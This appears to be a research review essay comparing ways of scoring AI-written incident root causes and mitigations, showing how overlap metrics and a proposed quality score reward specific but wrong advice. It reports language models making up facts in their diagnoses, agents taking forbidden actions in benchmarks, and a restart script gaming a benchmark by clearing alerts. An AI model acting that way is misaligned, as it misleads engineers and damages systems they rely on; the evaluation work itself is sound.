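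This is good advice for the incident, and the reference recommends most of it. Yet the rollback step contains only four of the nine reference words, so it falls in the band for actions that address the symptom and not the cause. Including the word "deployment" would have moved it up to the root-cause band. The connection pool check also contains four of the words. The monitoring step contains none, because "post-rollback" and "rollback" are different tokens, so this sensible precaution falls in the "unrelated or harmful" band.

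Those three actions score 0.50, 0.50 and 0, for a mean of 0.333, but the paper gives 0.42 for the same answer. One more matching word in the first or third action would make up the difference, so the printed text may be an edited version of what the program scored. The specificity figure is consistent with the printed text. The rollback scores 1.0 for its version number, the second action 0.67 for naming the database, and the third 0, for a mean of 0.557.

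### Wrong answers under the same rules

The published rules are simple enough to apply by hand to other answers. Each answer below is a single action, except the split reference. All get full marks for validity because none contains an impossible value, a contradiction or a malformed command.

| Answer | Effect | Specificity | Correctness | DQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollback database deployment to v2.3.0 verify auth-service connection pool | Changes the wrong system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
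| The reference, split into its two steps | Ends the errors | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| kubectl delete deployment auth-service | Removes the login service | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service | Ends the errors | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| reinstall v2.4.0 immediately | Reinstalls the faulty version | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| delete the database | Destroys the data | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
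| restart the payment service | Interrupts an unrelated service | 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 |
| investigate recent changes | Points towards the faulty release | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Every answer in the table passes except the last, which is vague but harmless. The rollback of the wrong system already had perfect recall and now has a perfect overall score. The command that would fix the incident ties with an instruction to reinstall the fault, and a command that removes the login service entirely scores higher than both. Reinstalling v2.4.0 scores slightly higher than the three-prompt system did.

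Averaging the score over actions also hides a dangerous step among good ones. By the printed wording, the three-prompt system's example has a DQ of 0.667. Adding "delete the database" as a fourth action raises it to 0.669, because the new action names a service and shares a word with the reference. Removing the advice to monitor error rates raises it to 0.80.

None of these wrong answers came from the study, and TinyLlama may never have written anything like them. The one answer the paper prints from the three-prompt system is sound. But if the model had written these wrong answers, the score would not have shown that they were wrong.

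### What "140 times" measures

The figure of 140 is 0.417 divided by 0.003. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is almost zero. An average of 0.003 over 115 trials means that nearly all scored exactly zero, and if one of those had scored 0.25, the ratio would have dropped to about 80. The same results give a 72 per cent improvement in overall DQ, or nearly a hundredfold improvement after subtracting the 0.40 that every answer got for validity.

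A single-prompt answer can score low for correctness without being wrong. "Investigate recent changes" shares no words with the reference, but a recent change did cause the failure. An engineer who followed the advice would look at the new deployment and be on the way to the right answer, though slowly. Most of the 140-fold difference comes from whether an answer names the service, the version and the connection pool.

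The figure shows only that, on one incident, three chained prompts got a very small model to use much more of the reference's vocabulary. It doesn't show that one system was right 140 times as often as the other. Engineers would probably still prefer the longer answer, judging by the two printed examples.

The paper emphasizes consistency almost as much. The three-prompt system's DQ had a standard deviation of zero, and Drammeh argues that a company could therefore promise its customers a fixed quality of advice. The zero is surprising because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which normally makes the wording vary between runs. The coarse scoring may explain some of it, since each action can get only five values for correctness and four for specificity. A fixed random seed may also have made some runs repeat. The paper doesn't report how many of the 116 answers had different wording.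 In any case, repeating one incident 116 times doesn't show how the system would do on another, and Drammeh lists the single scenario as a limitation.

Describing the single-prompt system's quality as "inconsistent" is even odder. Its scores had a mean of 0.403 and a standard deviation of 0.023, which would result if 113 answers scored exactly 0.400 and two scored about 0.58. In that case, the inconsistency would come entirely from two answers that scored higher than the rest.

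### The case for measuring specificity

Drammeh has a good reason for not relying on similarity alone. A text can be close to a reference without giving an engineer anything to do. During an outage, "investigate changes" leaves most of the work undone, whereas "rollback to v2.3.0" is something an engineer can carry out at once. A measure of incident advice ought to register that difference, and specificity does. (The correctness component is less of a departure. With nine different words in the reference, it is simply the recall version of ROUGE-1, sorted into bands.)

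Being easy to carry out is an advantage only if the action is right. A vague answer wastes time, but the engineer has to look at the system before acting on it. An engineer can paste a specific wrong answer straight into a terminal. The formula adds specificity to the total regardless of correctness, so a specific wrong answer always scores higher than an equally wrong vague one. The patterns are also easy to match. Any version number will do, including the faulty one, and one of the two patterns printed in the paper would accept any decimal, so "wait 0.5 seconds" would earn full marks.

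Specificity may also matter less with better models. Drammeh expects larger models to raise the single-prompt system's score from about 0.40 to 0.60 and the three-prompt system's from 0.69 to 0.85. If these guesses are right, a typical answer from either system would pass, and much of the gap between their pass rates of 1.7 and 100 per cent would disappear.

### The missing check by engineers

Drammeh acknowledges the main weakness in the limitations section, which warns that an answer may match the keywords and still be inappropriate for the circumstances, such as a "rollback during peak traffic without gradual migration". The study's own showcase answer comes close to this, since the third prompt told the model it was peak traffic hours and the printed actions include a rollback with no mention of doing it gradually. Kubernetes replaces a service's running copies in batches by default,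 so the command may well have been safe. But the score can't show whether it was, because it covers only the actions, not anything the model wrote about risk in its third reply.

As a remedy, Drammeh proposed that 10 to 15 engineers from different organisations rate 50 randomly chosen trials without knowing which system had produced them. The study was planned for the first quarter of 2026. Drammeh would then measure how far the raters agreed with each other, compare their ratings with the automatic scores and revise the scoring where the two differed. No results appear to have been published.

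Even that test would have been limited, because nearly all the single-prompt answers score 0.40 and all the three-prompt answers score 0.692. A high correlation would show little more than that engineers prefer the three-prompt answers, and couldn't show whether the score separates good specific advice from bad.

Other researchers have done this kind of check first. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, security engineers marked a sample of reports by hand and agreed with each other 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tuned their automatic scoring until it agreed with the engineers on 91.3 per cent of findings. *SIR-Bench* scores investigations, not remedies, so its scoring wouldn't transfer directly.

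In a July 2026 guide to AI agents for incident management, the software company Augment Code cites the unvalidated result, zero variance across 116 trials, as the finding of "a published empirical study". It doesn't mention alongside this that all the trials used one incident. The paper estimates that a team with 100 incidents a month would save $70,000 a year, but $50,000 of that comes from assuming that incidents would end 10 per cent sooner, which the study didn't test.

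Drammeh also suggests using DQ in live operations, where engineers would approve the actions and any recommendation scoring below 0.5 would get closer human review. But correctness needs a reference answer, which nobody has yet during a live incident, so only validity and specificity could be scored. On those two components, "delete the database" scores 0.60 and would not get the closer review, while "investigate recent changes" would.

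## Cloud incident recommendations judged by engineers

Drammeh never published the planned comparison with engineers' ratings, but Microsoft researchers had already run one on real incidents. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used more than 40,000 incidents from the company's cloud services. The researchers gave each model the title and summary from when the incident was opened, and the model wrote a root cause or a mitigation in free text. They scored these answers against what the engineers had eventually recorded, then asked the engineers who had resolved some of the incidents to rate the answers from 1 to 5.

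### Two sentences for 1,780 incidents

The study trained six models, all long obsolete, further on past incidents and compared them. RoBERTa and CodeBERT have 125 million parameters each. The other four models came from OpenAI, and the two largest have 175 billion each. The table gives the results for mitigations, with scores multiplied by 100. The NUBIA score uses several language models to estimate whether two texts mean the same thing.

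| Model | Different texts written | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | NUBIA | Owners' rating for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4 | 4.44 | 7.10 | 86.33 | 14.90 | 1.60 |
| CodeBERT | 2 | 6.02 | 4.40 | 86.83 | 27.89 | 1.52 |
| Curie | 1,669 | 5.47 | 8.03 | 85.65 | 15.30 | 2.28 |
| Codex | 1,743 | 5.53 | 8.15 | 85.68 | 15.77 | 2.28 |
| Davinci | 1,731 | 5.54 | 8.10 | 85.72 | 15.71 | 3.04 |
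| Code-davinci-002 | 1,696 | 6.76 | 10.22 | 86.17 | 17.58 | 3.16 |

CodeBERT generated only two different texts for 1,780 incidents, so its output can hardly have depended on the incident. It still had a higher BLEU score than Davinci, which has 1,400 times as many parameters and generated a different text nearly every time. The incident owners rated Davinci's recommendations twice as high as CodeBERT's.

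The scores designed to measure meaning did no better. CodeBERT had the highest BERTScore and NUBIA score of the six models. ROUGE-L and METEOR ranked it last, but they were no more reliable on root causes, where RoBERTa had the highest ROUGE-L score. RoBERTa produced 160 different texts for 2,621 incidents, and the owners rated it lowest for correctness.

The small models did well by writing stock sentences. Ahmed and colleagues give "the issue is self-mitigated" and "fix deployed to all regions" as examples for mitigations, and "There is a bug in the code" for root causes. Engineers often use phrases like these, so a model that always picks the most probable next word ends up writing them. The researchers had removed duplicate references, so a stock sentence could exactly match at most one, but it could share a few words with many. A model that tries to name the actual fix and gets it wrong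 may have no words in common with the reference.

The first of those sentences is also dangerous. An engineer who believed that an outage had ended by itself would leave it running.

One of the paper's success stories shows how much of a score can come from stock phrasing. A power loss had taken down several virtual machines, and the engineers recorded that the "DB team mitigated the upstream issue in the West US region". The model wrote "DB team mitigated the issue by restarting the service". The researchers call this relevant and valuable, but the record doesn't mention a restart. Its word-level F1 is 0.60, and five of the six matching words come from "DB team mitigated the issue". For the root cause of the same incident, the model wrote "Datacenter outage impacting multiple services", which is vague but fair, yet its F1 is 0.19.

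### How far to trust the owners' ratings

Only 25 owners took part. They also chose the best of five answers from each OpenAI model before rating it, but saw a single answer from RoBERTa and CodeBERT. That favours the OpenAI models, and it matters for the comparison with BLEU. If the score, too, takes the best of five answers, Davinci's BLEU rises from 5.54 to 10.66, well above CodeBERT's 6.02. So part of the conflict between BLEU and the owners comes from comparing a first answer with a hand-picked one. (NUBIA still prefers CodeBERT, by 27.89 to 25.61.)

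Comparisons among the OpenAI models don't have this problem, because the owners picked from five answers each time. Curie, Codex and Davinci had almost identical scores for mitigations, but the owners rated Davinci 0.76 points higher than the other two. For root causes, Davinci had the lowest BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore of all six models and the highest rating. With 25 incidents, the exact order could easily change. The finding about CodeBERT is safer because it doesn't depend on the survey, since two sentences can't be the right advice for 1,780 incidents.

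Ahmed and colleagues also found correlations from −0.42 to +0.62 between the overlap scores and the owners' ratings. If each correlation covers about 25 incidents, values between −0.4 and +0.4 would be common even with no real relationship, so this range is weak evidence either way. The researchers conclude that overlap scores are still useful for comparing models, which is odd because BLEU scored CodeBERT higher than Davinci in their study.

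One owner worried that a wrong suggestion would make engineers take longer to investigate. The study didn't measure this.

### Wording borrowed from old incidents

The next study, *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), avoided the best-of-five problem by taking one answer from each model. It put 20 similar past incidents into the prompt instead of training models on incidents. Eighteen owners rated the answers for 28 incidents.

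Text-Davinci-003, prompted this way, beat a specially trained GPT-3 on five of six scores, including ROUGE-L (18.01 against 14.39). But the owners saw no improvement in correctness, giving ratings of 1.69 and 1.72. Two versions of GPT-4 had nearly identical scores, with 19.89 and 19.86 on ROUGE-L, but their ratings were 2.47 and 2.13. The sample was small, so that difference may be due to chance. Both versions of GPT-4 did better than the older models on both the scores and the owners' ratings.

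Past incidents can raise an overlap score because they may help the model find the cause and because they supply the company's vocabulary. With relevant examples, GPT-4's ROUGE-L was 65 per cent higher than with random ones, while BERTScore was only 1.9 per cent higher. The researchers attribute some of this to word matching, which favours incidents described in similar terms. Since the owners didn't rate the answers written with random examples, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better diagnosis.

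### Made-up details and honest refusals

In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) examined the errors in incorrect answers. They also used Microsoft incidents, and compared three ways of using GPT-4. The first put ten similar past incidents into the prompt. The second also asked the model to think step by step. The third was an agent that could look up past incidents and details of the current one as it worked.

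The researchers warn that bad answers can "trivially boost" word overlap by restating the incident report or by being so generic that they could apply to almost anything, such as "there was a transient network issue". Two of the researchers therefore read the predictions and sorted them into categories. Correct answers were classed as precise, imprecise (missing some details) or correct with unrelated factual errors, often a repair that never took place. The categories for wrong answers were made-up facts, reasoning errors, failed searches for past incidents and claims that there wasn't enough evidence. The rest were classed as "other".

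The table has their scores for 500 incidents and their verdicts on 97 of the answers from each method.

| | Past incidents only | With step-by-step reasoning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 20.30 | 19.91 | 17.43 |
| METEOR | 24.11 | 22.02 | 18.72 |
| BERTScore | 86.6 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Correct | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| Correct with no factual errors | 28 | 37 | 34 |
| Wrong, with made-up facts | 29 | 11 | 4 |
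| Said there wasn't enough evidence | 11 | 19 | 39 |

The method with the highest ROUGE-L and METEOR scores made up facts in 39 of its 97 answers, including correct ones, while the agent did so in four. This method ranks last if only answers without made-up facts count.

The agent's low scores are probably due in part to its refusals. "There isn't enough evidence to determine the cause" has few words in common with any root cause, while a made-up cause tends to mention the right service and symptoms. The refusal is better for an engineer because it takes only a few seconds to read, while a plausible made-up cause can send the investigation in the wrong direction.

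Sometimes a model can only be honest by refusing to answer. Roy and colleagues give the example of an automatic alert that came without a description. A setting on a group of machines had drifted from its intended value. The alert was a false alarm if no customers were using the machines. Otherwise, an engineer had to start a repair job. The engineer could only find out which it was by querying a database, and would have had to run that query even if the model had guessed correctly.

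### CloudIR-Bench

Nobody outside Microsoft could check these results because the incidents were confidential. In October 2026, Tran, Ha and colleagues published *CloudIR-Bench*, which contains 950 incident reports from the public status pages of Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models for the root cause and the mitigation. They scored the answers with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore.

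They then drew 25 incidents at random from each of the five sources, read three models' answers, and marked them using categories adapted from Roy and colleagues. That makes 375 root causes and 375 mitigations, or 750 answers, although the paper's text gives the total as 700.

The models got 26.4 per cent of the 375 root causes right and 25.87 per cent of the 375 mitigations. Most of the right answers were missing details, and only seven root causes and eight mitigations were precise. The models made up facts in 177 of the wrong mitigations and declined to answer in only six.

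These verdicts may be a little harsh on the models. The annotators compared each answer with the one thing the engineers had reported doing, so they probably marked alternatives that would also have worked as wrong. The annotators also hadn't run the services themselves, and the paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed. But even if the true share of useful mitigations were twice as high, about half of the mitigations would still be bad advice.

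The next table shows the verdicts beside the scores. Each score is an unweighted average of the published results for the five sources, since the sample had equal numbers from each.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Root causes right, of 125** | 34 | 32 | 33 |
| ROUGE-L | 13.9 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| METEOR | 19.3 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| **Mitigations right, of 125** | 49 | 28 | 20 |
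| ROUGE-L | 10.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| METEOR | 18.6 | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| BERTScore | 77.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

For mitigations, ROUGE-L and METEOR put the three models in the right order, which is evidence in favour of overlap scores. But the scores didn't reflect the size of the differences. GPT-4.1 was right almost two and a half times as often as the DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), but its ROUGE-L score was only a fifth higher. BERTScore put Qwen slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 had 21 more right answers.

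The three models identified root causes correctly equally often, but their scores differed. The DeepSeek model's METEOR score was four points below GPT-4.1's, a wider gap than for mitigations. GPT-4.1 was no better at diagnosis on this sample, although the scores alone would have suggested it was.

The annotators read answers from three models, which did not include Qwen3-30B-A3B or GPT-5.2, so their scores can't be compared with the annotators' judgments. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a higher BERTScore for mitigations than GPT-4.1 at all five sources and a higher ROUGE-L at four. The newer GPT-5.2 had a lower ROUGE-L than GPT-4.1 on both tasks at every source. The published figures don't show whether GPT-5.2 gave worse advice or advice that was longer or worded differently.

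Readers can't calculate a rate of false passes either, because Tran and colleagues report average scores and total verdicts, but not the score of each answer they marked wrong.

### A wrong cause with a high score

The paper includes one such answer, for an incident in July 2022 when Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers. Engineers switched off file attachments and reversed the change.

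The model attributed the problem to "a failure in the file upload functionality", likely due to an issue with "the backend service, API, or database". Its mitigation described the incident as resolved by identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, updating users and conducting a post-mortem. Almost every resolved incident fits that description, so it doesn't help engineers resolve a particular one.

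Tran and colleagues say that the answer scored highly, but don't give the scores. The table shows ROUGE-L scores calculated by counting the words in the printed texts, ignoring punctuation. It also includes two invented answers that are short and correct.

| Answer | Useful? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The model's root cause | No, names the wrong cause | 0.26 |
| "a load balancer configuration change" | Yes | 0.21 |
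| The model's mitigation | No, fits any incident | 0.29 |
| "rolled back the load balancer change" | Yes | 0.26 |

On the scale of the previous table, the model's answers score 26 and 29. Without past incidents in the prompt, no model averaged more than 17 for root causes or 12 for mitigations at any source. The matching words in the mitigation are "the", "incident", "was", "by", "the", "file" and "and".

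Tran and colleagues attribute the root cause score to how engineers write. A recorded root cause often has the form "A due to B", where A is what went wrong for users and B is why. A is usually in the incident summary given to the model, so the model can copy A, guess at B and get credit for A.

To see when this beats a right answer, suppose A has a words and B has b words. One answer copies A and then adds b wrong words. Another gives only B, correctly.

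F1 of the copied symptom with a wrong cause = a ÷ (a + b)

F1 of the right cause alone = 2b ÷ (a + 2b)

The first is larger whenever a is more than √2 (about 1.4) times b. In the file-upload reference, nine words describe the configuration change and the other 14 describe its effects or join the two parts, so the ratio is about 1.6. If the first answer leaves out the wrong cause and only restates the symptom, it scores higher whenever A is longer than B.

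A model that gave both A and the correct B would score higher than a model that gave only one of them. But this matters less when three quarters of the diagnoses are wrong, because then the scores mostly rank wrong answers by how fully they describe the symptoms.

A mitigation based on the wrong cause could make the incident worse. An engineer who blamed the database might restart it, which would interrupt other services without fixing the load balancer.

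### Reports on planted faults

Researchers can check a diagnosis more reliably by causing the fault themselves. In *GALA*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two test applications, an online shop and a ticket-booking system, with 90 planted faults in each. Their system, GALA+, ranks the components most likely to be at fault and writes an incident report with recommended actions. They compared it with several other systems, including BARO, a statistical method whose findings a language model wrote up, and an agent called RCA-Agent.

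| Application | System | Ranked the faulty component first | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Model judge's grade, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | BARO | 14% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Shop | GALA+ | 74% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Tickets | BARO | 67% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Tickets | RCA-Agent | 32% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Tickets | GALA+ | 73% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

In the shop, BARO and GALA+ had the same ROUGE-L score, although GALA+ ranked the right component first five times as often. BARO ranked the right component in its top three in 88 per cent of cases, so its reports may often have mentioned it. In the ticket system, RCA-Agent matched GALA+ on ROUGE-L but was less than half as accurate. Tian and colleagues designed both GALA+ and the grading scheme, so the judge's grades should be treated with some caution, but the component rankings don't depend on anyone's opinion. They also report that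 independent engineers preferred GALA+.

METEOR picked out GALA+ both times, but it was misleading about root causes in CloudIR-Bench, so this result isn't enough to recommend it. ROUGE-L was one of the two scores that exposed CodeBERT's mitigations as weak in the 2023 Microsoft study, yet here it missed much larger differences. Some overlap score usually agrees with the human judgments or the planted faults, but which one varies, and nobody can tell which it will be without checking.

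Another option is to avoid comparing prose. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, object that text similarity "can mask partially incorrect diagnoses". They had models name a component and choose a type of fault, and marked each against a label. Half-right answers were common. On one dataset, Llama 3.2, a small model, included the right type of fault among its three guesses 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for random guessing. It had the right component 31 per cent of the time, and the right component and type together only 10 per cent. A similarity score could give partial credit for getting either one right. Marking against labels suits diagnosis better than mitigation, because there are too many possible repairs to fit on a short list.

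### The case for keeping overlap scores

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't establish whether a cause is correct. They keep the scores because earlier studies used them, which makes the results comparable, and because word overlap reflects whether a model has identified the key technical terms.

The first reason is weak because the earlier studies used different, private incidents, so a difference in scores could come from the data alone. The papers may also use different versions of BLEU. Ahmed and colleagues used a smoothed version, which gives some credit to an answer with no matching four-word run. In CloudIR-Bench, the BLEU score for mitigations is exactly zero for 13 of the 40 combinations of model and source, which suggests an unsmoothed version. Taken at face value, the two papers' scores would mean that Curie, a model from the GPT-3 era, gives advice nearly nine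 times as good as GPT-4.1's. CloudIR-Bench's own scores are also inconsistent. For most root cause results, BLEU is lower for the best of five answers than for the first, which is impossible under the paper's definition. Perhaps two versions of BLEU were mixed up.

The file-upload answer contains none of the technical terms "configuration", "change", "load" and "balancer". Overlap scores count correct technical terms, but they also count "the", which appears often in the references.

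Tran and colleagues objected to using a model judge instead because a model tends to favour its own answers, may not know enough about cloud systems, and can give different grades from run to run.

- Researchers can reduce the first problem by choosing a different model as the judge. Tian and colleagues had Qwen3 and Llama-4 grade reports written by GPT-4.1-mini, and Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 annotate the reasoning of open models. Where that isn't possible, researchers can at least disclose it. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of vehicle software, one of the two judges had also written the diagnoses, so the researchers reported the judges' ratings separately from the experts'.
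- The second objection applies with more force to word counts, which involve no knowledge of cloud systems whatsoever. A judge can also have help. Tian and colleagues gave theirs a checklist drawn up with eight engineers and a reference report that engineers had verified.
- The third is a real drawback. Tian and colleagues' two judges marked the same GALA+ reports from the shop for how well the evidence supported them, and one gave 1.8 out of 5 while the other gave 5.0. They agreed that GALA+ was best, but a pass mark of 3 would have produced opposite verdicts.

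An overlap score never varies like that. CodeBERT's two sentences got the same good marks every time. Tran and colleagues plan to try model judges in future work. Their 750 hand-marked answers would be a good place to start, because a judge's mark for each answer could be compared with the one given by hand.

Some of the newest benchmarks let an agent work on a running system and record what happens, instead of scoring its text. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) calculates its results from system records, including the share of an agent's actions that were forbidden or went beyond the affected part of the system. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 65 per cent on 20 tasks. The common failures included forbidden actions and repairs that didn't last, neither of which a word-overlap score could have detected.

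Generic answers can pass these tests too. According to *SREGym* (2026), a script that keeps restarting parts of the system can "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

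## Agreement between overlap scores and human judgement in other fields

Ahmed and colleagues had too few ratings from incident owners to establish how well overlap scores agree with human judgement. Researchers in other fields have made the same comparison for vehicle repairs, trivia questions, public policy and reviews of scientific papers, and have mostly found moderate agreement. How useful that is depends on whether people use the score to compare two models or to approve a single answer.

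### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. There are two common versions:

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's ranks in the two lists. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because, if there are no ties, (1 + τ) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both lists, so a τ of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the pairs are in the same order.

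Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both averages, so they can be high despite a serious mistake. Suppose an engineer ranks 20 answers from best to worst, and a score gives the same ranking except that it moves the worst answer, which deletes the database, to the top. Anyone who used the score to pick the best answer would delete the database, yet ρ is still 0.71 and τ is 0.80. With 100 answers, ρ would be 0.94. In general, ρ is 1 − 6/(n + 1) for n answers, so the same mistake lowers it less in a bigger test.

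### Warranty repairs

The closest match to incident advice is in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model on about two million vehicle warranty claims. The model gets the customer's complaint and the mechanic's finding about the cause, and writes the repair. Like a mitigation, a repair is a short text that names an action and its target. People scored how well the answers matched the recorded repairs, and the researchers compared those scores with automatic ones.

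| Score | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of BERT sentence embeddings | 0.733 | 0.607 | 80% |
| Model judge | 0.724 | 0.678 | 84% |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.683 | 0.564 | 78% |
| BERTScore | 0.676 | 0.537 | 77% |
| Single-word precision | 0.579 | 0.495 | 75% |
| BLEU | 0.579 | 0.467 | 73% |
| Two-word precision | 0.530 | 0.438 | 72% |

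BLEU puts roughly one pair in four in the wrong order, compared with one in two for random guessing. That may be accurate enough to compare two versions of a model over thousands of claims, as long as the errors don't favour one version, but not to approve a particular repair.

TF-IDF cosine also compares word counts, but it gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. It did much better than BLEU and slightly better than BERTScore, so anyone who has to use word overlap could easily improve it by weighting words this way. In the rollback example, a wrong version number would then lower the score more than a missing "to". A harmless synonym could still lower it as much as the wrong version number if it were equally rare.

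The paper also gives examples of answers that the model judge marked down, grouped by what was wrong with them. The scores in the next table come from counting the words, leaving out punctuation and the phrase that opens every entry.

| Recorded repair | Model's answer | What differs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 words, beginning "replace remove and replace tire due to impact" | replace tire | Only the wording | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
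| replace panoramic roof track and shade assembly | replace sunroof assembly | Level of detail | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| remove and replace heater hose assembly; remove and replace engine assembly | remove and replace engine | One repair is missing | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| reseal timing cover | replace timing cover | Wrong action | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| remove and replace oil filter adapter | remove and replace oil cooler | Wrong part | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

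F1 gives its lowest score to the only fully correct answer and its highest to the answer that replaces the wrong part. Precision gives full marks to the correct answer, but also to the one that leaves out a repair. Five examples can't show how often this happens, and the correlations show that it isn't the usual pattern. But the examples do show what kinds of answer appear in the pairs that BLEU misranks.

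Mo and colleagues found 81 answers among 1,500 that the judge had given low scores. Nineteen were correct but worded differently, 16 differed in level of detail, 17 left out a repair, six had the wrong action and 23 had the wrong part. These counts exclude any wrong answers that the judge scored highly, and there may have been many. The judge scored only 5 per cent of the 1,500 answers below 0.8, whereas people scored 18.5 per cent of a sample of 200 answers from the same model below 0.8. Unless that sample was unusually hard, the judge was much more lenient than people, even though it ranked answers in a similar order. A high correlation with human scores is therefore not enough to decide where to set the pass mark.

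One of the paper's tests involves a repair that is wrong only in context. Mechanics can often patch a punctured tyre, but US safety guidance is to replace the tyre if the sidewall is damaged. The records show a repair in only four of the 2,953 claims that mentioned sidewall damage. The trained model recommended a repair once, but two general-purpose models recommended it 65 and 262 times. If the record has "replace tire", the dangerous answer "repair tire" gets half marks on F1, the same as the harmless "replace wheel-tyre". The score doesn't take into account the complaint, which mentions the sidewall damage that makes a repair unsafe.

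### Trivia questions

*The Illusion of Progress*, a study of methods for detecting false answers, also compares human judgements with ROUGE-L scores, using a pass mark of 0.3, and with the verdicts of a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Three volunteers each marked 200 of Mistral's answers to questions that people had typed into Google.

ROUGE-L's agreement with the volunteers was 0.142, and the judge's was 0.723. These figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.799, so the judge did nearly as well as another person would have.

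The paper contradicts itself about what ROUGE-L got wrong. One passage credits it with high precision and blames it for overlooking false answers. The results table has the reverse, with a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957 at detecting them. All the figures in the table fit if the volunteers marked 70 of the 200 answers wrong, which gives these counts:

| | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
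| Wrong answers failed | 67 | 67 |
| Wrong answers passed (false passes) | 3 | 3 |
| Right answers passed | 30 | 106 |
| Right answers failed (false fails) | 100 | 24 |

In 100 of its 103 errors, ROUGE-L rejected a correct answer. The study is strong evidence that ROUGE-L can reject good answers, but it offers almost none that ROUGE-L accepts bad ones. The judge did better only because it rejected fewer correct answers.

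These aren't general error rates, because the researchers chose cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The appendix implies that the two disagreed in all 200 cases, but both must have been correct in at least 70, because their accuracies add up to 135 per cent. If exactly one had been correct each time, the accuracies would add up to 100 per cent.

False passes are rare here partly because Mistral's answers were much longer than the references, so almost all of them failed. The paper's larger comparison includes answers that are more like the references. It uses the judge's verdicts as the standard, and its figures are averages over three sets of questions.

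| Model and prompt | Share of ROUGE-L's fails that were right answers | Share of wrong answers that ROUGE-L passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 37% | 2.9% |
| Mistral, five examples of short answers | 26% | 6.8% |
| Llama, no examples | 27% | 7.4% |
| Llama, five examples of short answers | 13% | 9.4% |

When the prompt included examples, ROUGE-L's fails became more reliable but its passes became less reliable. On one set of questions, ROUGE-L marked 22.0 per cent of Llama's answers right and the judge marked only 18.3 per cent right, so at least about 150 answers must have passed ROUGE-L but failed the judge. The same is likely to happen with incident advice. Telling a model to answer in the style of the reference would remove many false fails, but it would also make wrong answers in that style more likely to pass.

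### Policy recommendations

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, studied advice that is harder to mark. They collected inspection reports and case reviews on care homes, foster care and child protection, and gave language models the evidence from each report without its recommendation. Specialists then rated 240 of GPT-4o's recommendations from 1 to 3. (The paper gives the number of raters as five in one place and two in another.)

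The specialists liked the recommendations. With no examples in the prompt, their average rating was between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, depending on the source of the reports, and between 2.46 and 2.55 for agreement with the original recommendation. Yet GPT-4o's BLEU scores on the same three sources were between 0.010 and 0.026, which alone would have suggested that the recommendations were very poor. Its ROUGE-L scores were between 0.18 and 0.22.

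No automatic score had a correlation above 0.5 with the specialists' ratings, and BLEU was the least reliable. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did better than two of the three model judges, which is a point in favour of word overlap. The ratings were bunched near the top of a three-point scale, so the answers would have been hard to rank even with a good score. The paper also takes the many p-values above 0.4 as a sign of correlation, but if they really are p-values, those correlations could easily be due to chance.

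The researchers also tried giving GPT-4o an example recommendation. For the care homes, this raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore very slightly, but the specialists' ratings fell on every criterion. For the other two sources, both ROUGE-L and the ratings fell.

The most useful result for operations is probably that the specialists, answering yes or no, considered only about 60 per cent of the recommendations actionable, although they rated nearly all of them coherent and relevant. Edwards and colleagues compared the automatic scores only with the ratings for agreement with the original recommendation. A better correlation would therefore have shown that a score can detect similar advice, but not advice an agency could use.

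### Telling systems apart

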